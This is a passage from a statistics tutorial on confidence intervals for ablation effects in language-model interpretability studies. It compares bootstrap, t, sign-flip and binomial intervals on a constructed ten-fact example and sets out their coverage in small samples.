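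The reversed percentile interval, which some textbooks call the basic bootstrap interval, uses the same resamples but a different argument. In the resampling, the "true" mean is known to be 1.00, and the middle 95% of resampled means miss it by between −0.48 and +0.65. If the real study's error has the same distribution, the observed mean may be up to 0.65 too high or 0.48 too low. The true mean then lies between 1.00 − 0.65 and 1.00 + 0.48, or about [0.35, 1.48]. In general the interval is

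[2 × mean − 97.5th percentile, 2 × mean − 2.5th percentile].

For skewed data, the reversed interval extends further in the wrong direction than the percentile interval, although the argument for it sounds more principled. That argument assumes that the size of the error does not depend on the sample drawn. But with effects like these, a sample that misses the strongly affected facts has both a low mean and a small spread, so its interval must extend many standard errors upwards to include the true average. Hesterberg considers the reversed interval useful for teaching but advises against using it in practice.

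He also points out that intuition tends to lead researchers to the same mistake. One very large effect is evidence that the population has a long upper tail, which another sample could easily have underrepresented, so the interval should extend further above the sample mean than below it. A researcher may instead suspect that the large effect has made the sample mean too high, and want the interval to extend further down. The percentile interval does extend further up, but in large samples it makes only about a third of the necessary correction.

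### The expanded percentile interval

Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval corrects the narrowness by moving the cut-offs outwards. Instead of 2.5%, it cuts off a share p at each end, where

p = Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This makes the interval match the t interval when the resampled means are normally distributed. For n = 10 the bracket is −1.054 × 2.262 = −2.385, so p is 0.0086. The endpoints are the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles of the resampled means, which are about [0.47, 1.82] here.

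The adjustment shrinks quickly as the sample grows. The lower cut-off is the 0.10th percentile for five facts, the 1.59th for twenty and the 2.03rd for forty. With five facts, only ten of 10,000 resampled means lie beyond each endpoint, so the interval depends on very rare draws. Even with the adjustment, the interval has no separate correction for skewness.

### The BCa interval

Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap CIs*, write that BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") makes three corrections to the usual estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. It uses the shape of the resampled distribution instead of assuming a normal curve, corrects for bias, and allows the standard error to change with the true value, which is the "acceleration".

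In practice, BCa is a percentile interval with shifted cut-offs. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, gives the formulas. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resampled means below the observed mean:

z₀ = Φ⁻¹(share of resampled means below the observed mean).

The acceleration a comes from the original effects. For a mean it is

a = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)³ / (6 × [Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²]^(3/2)),

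where d̄ is the mean effect. The interval then replaces each of the usual cut-offs, z = −1.96 and z = 1.96, with the percentile

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))).

If z₀ and a are both zero, this returns the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the ten facts, the cubed deviations add up to 14.7 and the squared ones to 8.7, so a is 0.095. The skewness comes almost entirely from fact 10, whose cubed deviation is 15.6. About 54% of the resampled means fall below 1.00, so z₀ is also about 0.095. The cut-offs move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to about the 7th and 99.6th, and the interval is about [0.60, 1.92].

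Both endpoints are higher than those of the percentile interval. The lower endpoint moves up because a sample with a mean well above the true average would usually also have a large standard error, so the interval can extend fewer standard errors below the sample mean. The upper endpoint depends on the top 0.4% of the resamples, about 40 out of 10,000, and nearly all of these contain fact 10 at least four times.

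The BCa formulas assume that some change of scale would make the estimate approximately normal, with a bias of z₀ standard errors and a standard error that changes at rate a. Researchers don't need to find that scale or have a formula for the standard error, which makes BCa easy to apply to complicated statistics. It is the default method in SciPy. However, Owen notes that a BCa interval for a mean can't extend beyond the smallest or largest observed effect. The same is true of the percentile and expanded intervals.

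### The bootstrap-t interval

The bootstrap-t interval keeps the form of Student's t interval but replaces the table of t values with one made from the data. For every resample, the program calculates how many standard errors separate the resampled mean from the original one, using the standard error of that resample:

```
for b = 1 to 10000:
    x = n effects drawn from d, with replacement
    t[b] = (mean(x) - mean(d)) / se(x)
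lower = mean(d) - se(d) * (97.5th percentile of t)
upper = mean(d) - se(d) * (2.5th percentile of t)
```

Here se is the standard deviation divided by √n. The upper percentile of the t values sets the lower endpoint, and the lower percentile sets the upper endpoint, because when a study's mean is too low, the interval has to extend further up to include the true average.

On the ten facts, the upper endpoint is far above the mean. In the 35% of resamples that omit fact 10, the mean is typically about 0.72 and its standard error falls from 0.31 to about 0.14, so the mean is about 2 standard errors below 1.00. About 11% of all resamples omit both fact 9 and fact 10. Their means centre on 0.60 with a standard error of around 0.09, so they are more than 4 standard errors below 1.00. These resamples produce the lowest t values.

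The 2.5th percentile of the t values is roughly −5.5, compared with −2.26 in Student's table, so the interval is about [0.54, 2.7]. Its upper endpoint allows for the fact that the real study, like those resamples, may have missed most of the strongly affected facts, making its estimated error too small. But the interval's length depends heavily on whether one or two facts are in the sample, so two teams with similar data could report very different upper endpoints.

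If all ten effects in a resample are equal, its standard error is zero and its t value is infinite. This happens once in a billion resamples when the ten original effects all differ, but far more often when many of them are equal, as with counts or yes/no outcomes. In the rare cases where more than 2.5% of the t values are infinite in the same direction, the interval has infinite length.

To avoid this, Owen gives every fact a random positive weight in each resample, equal to 4 times a draw from a Beta(1/2, 3/2) distribution. Many weights are close to zero, but none is zero, so some variation always remains. The program then computes a weighted mean, a weighted standard deviation and a t value, and continues as before. Across a range of small-sample settings, this "beta bootstrap t" gave shorter intervals than the ordinary version.

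Hesterberg also gives a formula that corrects Student's t interval for skewness without resampling:

mean + (s/√n) × [κ(1 + 2t²) ± t], with κ = skewness/(6√n).

He estimates the skewness by the average cubed deviation divided by s³. For the ten facts, the estimate is 1.55, which gives κ = 0.082 and an interval of [0.58, 1.99]. The formula works only for a mean, and it needs adjusting when a very small sample is strongly skewed.

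When a statistic has no formula for its standard error, the bootstrap-t needs a second level of resampling. The program draws, say, 100 further resamples from each of the 10,000, about a million in total, and uses the spread of the statistic within each set of 100 as the standard error. The double bootstrap uses a similar second level to check how often intervals computed from the resamples contain the original estimate, and adjusts the cut-offs until 95% of them do. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) surveys this kind of calibration alongside BCa and bootstrap-t.

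### How the intervals compare on the ten facts

| Interval | Result | Distance below the mean | Distance above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | [0.30, 1.70] | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Percentile | about [0.52, 1.65] | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Reversed percentile | about [0.35, 1.48] | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Expanded percentile | about [0.47, 1.82] | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| BCa | about [0.60, 1.92] | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | [0.58, 1.99] | 0.42 | 0.99 |
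| Bootstrap-t | about [0.54, 2.7] | 0.46 | 1.7 |

All seven intervals exclude zero, so the choice of method doesn't affect the conclusion that ablation weakens the model's answers on average. The choice matters much more for claims about the size of the effect. Six of the intervals exclude a mean effect of 2, though the skewness-adjusted t interval only barely does, and the bootstrap-t interval includes it.

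Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true effect in repeated studies, and it cannot be read from the width of one interval. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (Zrimšek and Štrumbelj, 2024) reviewed simulation studies published since 1981 and found that researchers most often recommend BCa, largely on theoretical grounds, but that the bootstrap-t does better for the mean. Researchers should choose the method before they see the results, because the endpoints in the table differ enough that they could pick a convenient one afterwards.

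### How many resamples to draw

Two people who bootstrap the same ten facts will get slightly different intervals because their programs draw different resamples. More resamples reduce this simulation noise. Hesterberg asks how many it takes for the share of the full bootstrap distribution below the lower endpoint to lie between 2.25% and 2.75%, instead of exactly 2.5%, in 95% of runs. With r resamples, this requires

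1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / r) ≤ 0.0025,

which gives r ≥ 14,982. His usual 10,000 falls somewhat short of this, and he advises drawing more when a result is borderline.

In 1993, Bradley Efron considered 1,000 resamples enough for confidence intervals. Computers were slower then, and he weighed simulation noise against the much larger uncertainty from the original sample. Hesterberg objects that data are valuable and computer time is plentiful, so there is little reason to let the random draws influence a conclusion.

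On the ten facts, the upper end of the percentile interval typically varies by about 0.03 from run to run with 1,000 resamples and by about 0.01 with 10,000. The upper end of the BCa interval varies more, by about 0.06 and 0.02, because it lies further out in the tail. Drawing 10,000 resamples takes little compute because each one only averages ten stored effects and doesn't require running the model again.

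Drawing more resamples reduces the simulation noise, but it doesn't add prompts. With ten facts, a program could remove that noise by going through all 92,378 distinct resamples and weighting each by its probability, but the bootstrap standard error would still be 0.295. Halving it would take about 40 facts with a similar spread of effects.

### Medians and trimmed means

Since fact 10 influences the mean so much, researchers may prefer a statistic that depends on it less. The bootstrap procedure stays the same, except that another function replaces `mean`. Hesterberg lists this flexibility as an advantage of the bootstrap, since medians and trimmed means have no simple textbook formulas for an interval.

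The median effect on the ten facts is 0.70, and its percentile interval is [0.40, 1.30]. With ten facts, each resampled median is either one of the observed effects or the midpoint between two of them, so the distribution consists of a few separate spikes. With an odd number of facts, the resampled median is always one of the observed effects. The positions of the spikes depend on the gaps between the effects near the middle, such as the one between 0.6 and 0.8, which could easily be different in another sample. The spread of the resampled medians can therefore be a poor estimate of the standard error.

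The bootstrap interval is better than this suggests. An exact method for the median uses the ordered effects as endpoints. The range from the third smallest to the third largest effect, [0.4, 1.1], has 89% coverage, and the range from the second smallest to the second largest, [0.3, 1.7], has 98%. No range chosen this way has 95% coverage. The bootstrap interval lies between these two, which agrees with Hesterberg's observation that percentile intervals for a median usually end at or next to the exact endpoints.

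The smoothed bootstrap reduces the spikes by adding a little random noise to every effect it draws. Zrimšek and Štrumbelj cite a simulation study with samples of 10 and 100 in which smoothing improved the standard error of the median. Hesterberg finds that smoothing helps somewhat but the result is still not great. At this sample size, the exact interval is simpler and has known coverage.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median that leaves out a fixed share of the lowest and highest effects and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end of the constructed data removes facts 1 and 10 and gives 0.79. Step 3 requires the program to sort and trim every resample. Removing fact 10 once and then bootstrapping the other facts would treat the decision to remove it as certain. With trimming inside each resample, fact 10 still contributes to the 26% of resamples that contain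 it at least twice, because only one copy is removed. The bootstrap distribution of the trimmed mean is less lumpy than that of the median because the trimmed mean averages eight effects instead of two.

The median and trimmed mean also describe the effect on typical facts rather than the average effect. The median would still be 0.70 if ablation reduced the score on fact 10 by 35 instead of 3.5. This insensitivity is useful if the value for fact 10 might be a measurement error, but in an ablation study that value may be the most important result, because the component could be essential for a small class of facts. If a paper's claim is about the average effect, the interval has to be for the mean, even though fact 10 makes it wide.

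## How reliable the intervals are with 3 to 100 prompts

All seven intervals for the ten constructed facts are labeled 95%, but some of the methods used to compute them produce intervals that contain the true mean less than 95% of the time. To measure a method's real coverage, statisticians draw thousands of small samples from a pool with a known mean, compute an interval from each and find the share of intervals that contain that mean. In simple cases they can calculate this share exactly.

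Here n is the number of independently sampled facts, not the number of prompts. Similarly, *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computes case-clustered intervals for AI agents on 97 data-analysis tasks, where n is the number of industrial cases (15).

### Why percentile intervals are too short

If the effects follow a normal distribution, the resampled means do too, approximately, and the percentile interval is close to

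mean ± 1.96 × s√((n − 1)/n) / √n.

A 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean whenever Student's ratio, (sample mean − true mean)/(s/√n), lies within ±1.96√((n − 1)/n), which is ±1.86 for ten prompts. A t distribution with nine degrees of freedom stays within that range 90% of the time, so the interval misses the true mean in about one study in ten instead of the intended one in twenty.

The same calculation gives a coverage of about 85% for five facts, 91% for 12, 92% for 15, 93% for 20 and 94% for 50. Normal data are the easiest case, and Student's t interval covers exactly 95% at every sample size when the data are normal, so the shortfall comes from the percentile method and not from anything unusual in the effects. Hesterberg, who teaches the percentile interval as a quick first tool, warns that it "badly under-covers in small samples".

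### The exact result for three facts

With three prompts, there are 27 equally likely ordered resamples. One of them contains the smallest effect three times. Its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval cuts off at each end, so the lower endpoint is the smallest effect. The upper endpoint is the largest effect for the same reason. The interval is therefore the range of the data, and drawing more resamples doesn't change that.

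If the pool has a symmetric, continuous distribution, each of the three effects is equally likely to fall above or below the centre. The range from the smallest effect to the largest misses the centre only if all three fall on the same side, which has probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. Its coverage is therefore 75%, whether the distribution has light or heavy tails.

Skewness lowers coverage further. In the constructed table, seven of the ten effects lie below the mean of 1.00. If the pool has the same split, all three effects fall below the mean in 34% of studies (0.7³) and above it in 3% (0.3³), which leaves 63% coverage.

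This argument also applies to the expanded percentile and BCa intervals, because neither can extend beyond the observed effects. For a symmetric pool, the range of n effects contains the centre with probability 1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 87.5% for four facts, 93.75% for five and 96.9% for six. With fewer than six facts, no interval that stays within the observed range can have 95% coverage.

Student's t interval can extend beyond the data, and in samples this small it extends far beyond them. If a study had only facts 2, 5 and 8, with effects of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, the percentile interval would be [0.3, 1.1] and the t interval [−0.34, 1.67]. For two facts, the t interval is 12.7 times as wide as the gap between them, even though Owen notes that it is exact for normal data. A BCa interval for two facts runs from one value to the other, so it would cover the centre of a symmetric pool half the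 time.

With three different effects, the ordinary 95% bootstrap-t interval covers the whole number line, because more than 2.5% of the resamples in each direction have an infinite t value. Owen's version with Beta weights stays finite, and it covered the mean of normal data 93.6% of the time at n = 3. That is close to the 95% target. Student's t does better on normal data, but three effects are too few to tell whether the data are normal.

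### The sign-flip test

Researchers often mainly want to know whether ablation has any systematic effect. They can test this with the sign-flip test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. It is the paired version of the permutation test that Hesterberg teaches for comparing two groups, which repeatedly shuffles the group labels. In an ablation study, the labels are "clean" and "ablated", and swapping them for one fact changes its effect from d to −d.

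If ablation made no systematic difference, every combination of plus and minus signs on the n effects would be equally likely. The program computes the mean effect for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed mean. In the constructed data all ten effects are positive, so only the all-positive and all-negative combinations are that extreme, and p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

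No dataset of a given size can produce a smaller p-value than one in which all effects have the same sign.

| Facts | Smallest possible two-sided p-value | Highest coverage of an interval inside the data (symmetric pool) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 93.75% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 99.8% |

The two columns add up to 100% because they describe the same event, in which all effects fall on one side of zero. With three positive effects, a percentile interval always excludes zero. This doesn't establish significance at the 5% level, because chance alone would give three effects of the same sign in a quarter of studies. Effects on five facts can't reach that level either, however large and consistent they are.

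To get an interval from the test, researchers subtract a candidate value from every effect, run the test, and keep the candidate if p is above 0.05. A shortcut is to use the mean effect of each subset of facts. Ten facts have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and if the pool is symmetric, the subset means divide the number line into 1,024 stretches that are equally likely to contain the centre. Leaving out the lowest 25 and highest 25 stretches gives 95.1% coverage. For the constructed facts, this interval is [0.44, 1.73], which is close to the t interval of [0.30, 1.70] but has a higher lower end.

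The sign-flip test assumes that effects are symmetric around zero. For example, a pool in which 90% of the facts have effects near −0.1 and 10% have effects near +0.9 has a true mean of zero but is not symmetric. A sample of ten facts contains no positive effects 35% of the time, and the test then gives p = 0.002. It is correct to reject symmetry in that case, but wrong to conclude that the average effect is negative. A small p-value from this test is therefore better evidence that ablation does something than evidence about the size or sign of the average effect.

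### Skewed effects

Ablation effects are often skewed, because a component may matter a little for most facts and a lot for a few. Owen's standard example of skewed data is the exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long upper tail. Its mean and standard deviation are both 1. Its skewness is 2, compared with an estimated 1.55 for the constructed facts. Owen drew 10,000 samples of ten values from this distribution and computed the intervals from 2,000 resamples of each sample.

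| Interval, n = 10 | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| Bootstrap-t with Beta weights | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Ordinary bootstrap-t | 94.2% | 1.87 |

Intervals with higher coverage are longer. The ordinary bootstrap-t interval is on average 60% longer than the BCa interval, and its length varies a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Using Beta weights reduces the standard deviation to about 0.8 but lowers coverage by one percentage point.

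The constructed data help explain why most methods produce intervals that miss the true mean too often. Suppose one tenth of the pool consists of strongly affected facts like fact 10 and the rest resemble the other nine, so the pool mean is 1.00. Then 35% of ten-fact studies will include no strongly affected fact. In those studies, a typical t interval has an upper limit near 1.04 and a typical percentile interval has one near 0.98, so many of these intervals miss the pool mean.

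At n = 10, BCa intervals are still too narrow, for the same reasons as percentile intervals, even though BCa corrects for skewness. Owen found their coverage below 95% in every small-sample setting he tried, and he rules out BCa as a general method for the mean of a small sample. Hall, in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, judged BCa and the bootstrap-t the most promising methods then available, but his comparison used approximations that improve as the sample grows.

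The best of the other intervals depends on how much extra length a percentage point of coverage is worth, and statisticians don't agree on that. Owen tried the Winkler score, which is an interval's length plus 40 times the distance by which it misses. A bootstrap-t with exponential weights had the best average score, although it covered the mean only 89.4% of the time, and Owen finds this result unreasonable. His subjective judgement, as he calls it, is that the ordinary and Beta-weighted versions are both reasonable choices and that the coverage of Student's t is unacceptably low on these data.

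Nearly all the methods have coverage that is too low when the data are more extremely skewed. The lognormal distribution, which comes from exponentiating normal data, has a skewness of 6.2. In Owen's 1988 simulations, none of the bootstrap methods got much above 90% coverage on it, even with 20 observations.

### Outliers in both directions

L'Ecuyer, Nakayama and colleagues (2023) ranked the methods very differently in *Confidence Intervals for Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo Estimators*, a large study of another small-sample problem. They compared three intervals on 2,400 tasks and concluded that Student's t was more reliable than even the bootstrap-t. Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo computes an integral by evaluating a function at randomised, evenly spread points. Researchers repeat the computation a few times and need an interval for the mean of the results.

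A method failed a task if fewer than 927 of its 1,000 intervals contained the true value. Student's t failed on 3 tasks, the bootstrap-t on 81, and the percentile interval on about 1,690. (Owen's article on the bootstrap-t gives 1,698, while *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (2026) gives 1,689.) The percentile interval failed so often partly because it is too narrow. With ten results per task, it contains the true value only 90% of the time even when the data are normal, so it would fail this test.

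The results in this study were nearly symmetric but had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values were common on both sides. Student's t works well on such data because an outlier that shifts the mean also raises the standard error. For example, if one of n effects has a large value M and the others are zero, the mean and the standard error are both M/n. The mean is then one standard error from zero, so the t interval includes zero however large M is. With symmetric tails, the true mean would be near zero, so the interval would be right to include it. In a skewed pool, the t interval is most likely to miss the true mean when the sample has no outliers, and then there is no outlier to widen it.

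Heavy symmetric tails can make the t interval too wide. *Quasi-Monte Carlo confidence intervals using quantiles of randomized nets* (2025) compares it with the interval from the second smallest to the second largest of nine results, which contains the median with 96.1% probability. The simpler interval's coverage stayed close to 96.1%, while outliers made the t intervals much wider and raised their coverage above 97%.

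The component being ablated determines which study is the better guide. If the component helps on almost every fact and is crucial for a few, the effects will look like Owen's exponential data. If it helps on some facts and hurts on others to a similar degree, they will look more like the integration results. Researchers can often tell which case applies before they choose a method, either from the kind of component or from an earlier study of similar prompts.

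### How the error shrinks with more facts

Hall's approximations show how coverage depends on the shape of the pool. Let γ be the skewness and κ the excess kurtosis, which is zero for normal data and large when extreme values are common. For large n, the coverage of a 95% interval differs from 95% by about

(2/n) × φ(1.96) × C,

where φ(1.96) = 0.058 is the height of the normal curve at 1.96 and C depends on the method. The table applies the formula to ten exponential observations, for which γ = 2 and κ = 6.

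| Interval | C | Predicted coverage | Owen's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | −0.72κ − 0.37γ² − 3.35 | 84% | not included |
| Student's t | 0.14κ − 2.12γ² | 86% | 90.0% |
| BCa | −2.63κ + 3.11γ² − 3.35 | 87% | 87.7% |
| Bootstrap-t | −2.84κ + 4.25γ² | 95% | 94.2% |

Owen's article on the bootstrap-t prints the factor in the coverage-error formula as 1/n, but Owen (2025) derives 2/n in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*. The exact calculation for normal data confirms 2/n. At n = 20, the percentile interval's coverage is 2.1 percentage points below 95%, and the formula gives a shortfall of 2.0 points with 2/n and 1.0 with 1/n.

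The constant −3.35 reflects the fact that percentile and BCa intervals are too narrow even on normal data. Skewness lowers the coverage of Student's t, through the term −2.12γ², whereas kurtosis slightly raises it. This matches both the exponential simulation and the integration study. The formula is less useful for ranking the bootstrap methods on heavy-tailed data. With no skewness, it predicts lower coverage for the bootstrap-t than for the percentile interval once κ exceeds about 1.6, yet the bootstrap-t did far better in the integration study. For small lognormal samples, the formula predicts negative coverage. It helps identify which features of the data matter for each method, but its exact numbers are unreliable when n is small and the tails are heavy.

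Intervals can also have nearly the right two-sided coverage but miss much more often on one side than the other. For 100 exponential observations, the corresponding one-sided formulas predict that 95% Student's t intervals will miss the true mean 5.9% of the time, with the whole interval below the mean in about 4.6% of studies and above it in only 1.3%. In an ablation study with a few strongly affected facts, the interval is therefore much more likely to understate a component's average effect than to overstate it.

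The imbalance shrinks only with the square root of n, so recommended sample sizes differ widely. A common rule of thumb is that 30 observations are enough for Student's t. Hesterberg wants the miss rate on each side to be within 0.25 percentage points of 2.5%, which takes at least 4,815 observations for exponential data. Boos and Hughes-Oliver, whom Owen cites, require only 94% coverage overall and suggest at least (5.66γ)² observations, where γ is the skewness. That comes to 128 for exponential data and about 77 for a pool with the estimated skewness of the constructed facts.

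Skewness is hard to detect in a small sample. The estimator that gave 1.55 for the ten facts cannot exceed 2.3 for any ten numbers or 1.1 for any five, even if they come from a lognormal pool with a skewness of 6.2. A sample that looks only mildly skewed is therefore weak evidence that the pool is only mildly skewed. Researchers who expect some facts to depend heavily on the component should plan for skewness whether or not such a fact appears in their sample.

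### Checks on real data and other statistics

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, based their simulations on real datasets because simulations from textbook distributions may not resemble real measurements. They used 24 image-analysis tasks, with 19 trained models for each of two types of task, and measured the coverage and width of several common intervals. The sample size needed for reliable coverage ranged from a few dozen cases to several thousand, depending on the performance measure, the kind of task and the way of averaging. Averages that gave each class equal weight needed more cases than averages over all cases. An ablation study that averages within each relation and then across relations may have a similar problem, since a relation with two or three facts counts as much as one with thirty.

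Interpretability researchers could run the same kind of check wherever a program can easily generate prompts. They could ablate a component on all 40,000 two-name sentences in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues and treat the mean effect as the true value. They could then draw thousands of sets of ten sentences, compute an interval from each set, and count how many intervals contain the true value. The result would apply only to that component and task, but it would show how skewed real ablation effects can be and which methods can handle the skew.

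Coverage also depends on the statistic. *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) tests intervals for a fitted exponent that describes how quickly an error shrinks. With 32 normally distributed replicates, BCa intervals contained the true exponent 92.7% of the time. A t interval whose standard error was computed by leaving out one replicate at a time had coverage close to 95% and was 10% wider. BCa intervals can therefore be slightly too narrow even with around 30 observations in favourable conditions, and a small increase in width can correct this.

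### Why no interval for a mean comes with a guarantee

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful method has at least 95% coverage for every pool. *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2025) gives their conditions: every pool under consideration has a finite mean, any number could be the mean of some pool, and mixing two possible pools gives another possible pool. Under these conditions, if a method's interval contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every pool, it also contains any other given number at least 95% of the time.

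A very rare fact can change the mean without appearing in the sample. If a pool has a mean effect of 1.00, replacing one fact in a thousand with a fact whose effect is 1,001 raises the mean to 2.00. But 99% of ten-fact samples from the altered pool contain no such fact and look like samples from the original pool. A method that works for every pool must include 2.00 in 95% of its intervals for the altered pool. Since the samples are nearly always the same, it must also include 2.00 in at least 94% of its intervals for the original pool, where the true mean is 1.00.

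We can close the remaining gap by making the rare facts rarer and their effects larger. If they make up a share ε of the pool, a sample of n facts includes one with probability at most nε. However small ε is, a large enough effect can move the mean to any number m. The method must therefore include m in at least 95% − nε of its intervals for the original pool, and we can make nε as close to zero as we like. This is true for every m, so the intervals have to be uselessly wide.

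If researchers can rule out absurd values beforehand, such as an effect of 1,001 logits, the theorem no longer applies and a guaranteed interval becomes possible. For example, Hoeffding's inequality gives at least 95% coverage for effects within any known range, with a half-width equal to the length of the range times √(ln 40/(2n)). These intervals are very wide in small samples. If all effects must lie between −5 and 5, the interval for ten facts is the mean plus or minus 4.3, and it takes 738 facts to reduce the half-width to 0.5. Newer methods use the observed variance to narrow such intervals, but Owen notes that in general they remain much wider than intervals based on the normal approximation. Researchers can also assume symmetry, which gives the sign-flip interval its exact coverage. The theorem doesn't apply to yes/no outcomes, since they can only be 0 or 1.

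In a small study, every practical interval for a mean effect in logits therefore depends on the assumption that the pool contains no rare facts with effects large enough to change the average. The sample can't verify this assumption, so researchers have to justify it from what they know about the model and the task.

### Choosing a method and the number of facts

The recommendations in this table are judgements based on the results above. No single study establishes them, and the boundaries between the rows are approximate.

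| Independent facts | Recommended | Best avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | List every effect. Add a t interval if a roughly normal pool is plausible. | All bootstrap intervals, and claims of significance based on them |
| 6 to 15 | Use the sign-flip test for whether there is an effect. For its size, use Student's t if the pool is probably symmetric and the Beta-weighted bootstrap-t if it is probably skewed. | Percentile and BCa intervals |
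| 15 to 50 | Use the bootstrap-t for skewed effects and Student's t for symmetric ones. For statistics with no standard error formula, use the expanded percentile interval. | A plain percentile interval as the only result |
| Over 50 | The methods mostly agree for mild skewness. Use the bootstrap-t if a few facts dominate the mean. | Assuming that the sample includes the rarest facts |

The limit of six comes from the sign-flip test and from the intervals that can't extend beyond the range of the data. Fisher and Hall, whose work Owen reviews, also expected tied values in the resamples to cause problems for the bootstrap-t with six or fewer observations. BCa becomes more acceptable above 50 facts, where its narrowness reduces coverage by less than one percentage point on normal data.

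Researchers can also choose the number of prompts, n, based on the precision they want. The half-width of a t interval is the t multiplier times the standard deviation of the effects, divided by √n.

| Facts | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width for the constructed effects (s = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

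Going from five facts to ten narrows the interval by more than a factor of √2, because the t multiplier also falls from 2.78 to 2.26. Beyond about 20 facts, the multiplier hardly changes. For effects like the constructed ones, a half-width of 0.5 logits requires 18 facts, and 0.25 logits requires 62.

For the typical connections that Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was about half the mean. With that spread, ten facts would give the mean effect to within about 36%, 27 facts to within 20%, and 50 facts to within 14%. Showing that an effect exists takes fewer facts than measuring its size. If the effects are normally distributed and their true mean equals one standard deviation, a t test on ten facts has about an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The same chance requires 34 facts if the mean is half a standard deviation, and about 200 if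 it is one fifth.

These plans need a standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot study. With ten normally distributed effects, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.69 to 1.83 times the observed one. The required number of facts grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a study planned for 62 facts could require anywhere from about 30 to 200. The uncertainty is even larger for skewed effects, and a pilot that misses the strongly affected facts will make the study too small.

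## Effects counted as changed or unchanged answers

Researchers often count how many answers change under ablation instead of measuring how much the scores change. Each fact then contributes 1 if the model's answer goes from right to wrong and 0 if it stays right. In the constructed data, the model gets all ten answers right before ablation, and ablation flips only fact 6, whose logit difference falls from 0.1 to −0.7. The effect is therefore 10%.

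### When no answer changes

If ablation had flipped none of the ten answers, all ten effects would be zero, every resample would contain only zeros, and the percentile interval would be [0, 0]. Drawing more resamples wouldn't help, and neither would switching to BCa, the bootstrap-t or Student's t, because all of these methods need some variation in the sample.

An interval of [0, 0] implies that ablation never changes an answer in the pool, which ten facts can't establish. If ablation changes 10% of the answers in the pool, 35% of ten-fact studies (0.9¹⁰) will contain no changed answers. Even if it changes 20%, 11% of studies will contain none.

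In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models count records scattered through a long text. In one experiment, they tried to raise or lower the count given by Gemma-4-E4B, a Google model, by adding a vector to its internal activations. They used ten prompts that the model had answered correctly, and none of its answers changed.

The same problem occurs at 100%. In another experiment, Shan and colleagues copied the activations at the answer position from one prompt into a prompt with a different number of records. Gemma then gave the first prompt's count in all 26 pairs, so every bootstrap draw equalled 100% and the interval had no width. A second model, Qwen3-8B, gave the first prompt's count in 23 of 24 pairs, and that single failure was enough to produce an interval from 88.5% to 100%.

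### Intervals designed for yes/no outcomes

If the facts are independent, the number of flips follows a binomial distribution, so researchers can calculate an interval without resampling. Let k be the number of flips among n facts, p = k/n the observed flip rate, and θ the unknown rate in the pool. The usual normal formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Its standard error uses the observed rate, so it is zero when p is 0 or 1.

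The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate value of θ would imply. It contains every θ for which p lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Squaring this condition gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the endpoints:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For zero flips, the lower endpoint is 0 and the upper one is z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/13.84 = 0.28 for ten facts.

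The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower endpoint is the θ at which k or more flips would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper endpoint is the θ at which k or fewer would. For zero flips in ten, the upper endpoint solves (1 − θ)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 0.31. In general, the endpoints are percentiles of Beta distributions:

- The lower endpoint is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0.
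- The upper endpoint is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), or 1 if k = n.

A Bayesian interval can use a uniform prior for θ, which treats every flip rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand. The distribution after seeing the data is then Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which has the effect of adding one imaginary flip and one imaginary non-flip to the data. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this distribution.

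| Interval | No flips in 10 | 1 flip in 10 | Coverage if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | [0, 0] | [0, 0.3] | 65% |
| Normal formula | [0, 0] | [−0.09, 0.29] | 65% |
| Wilson | [0, 0.28] | [0.02, 0.40] | 93% |
| Clopper-Pearson | [0, 0.31] | [0.003, 0.45] | 99% |
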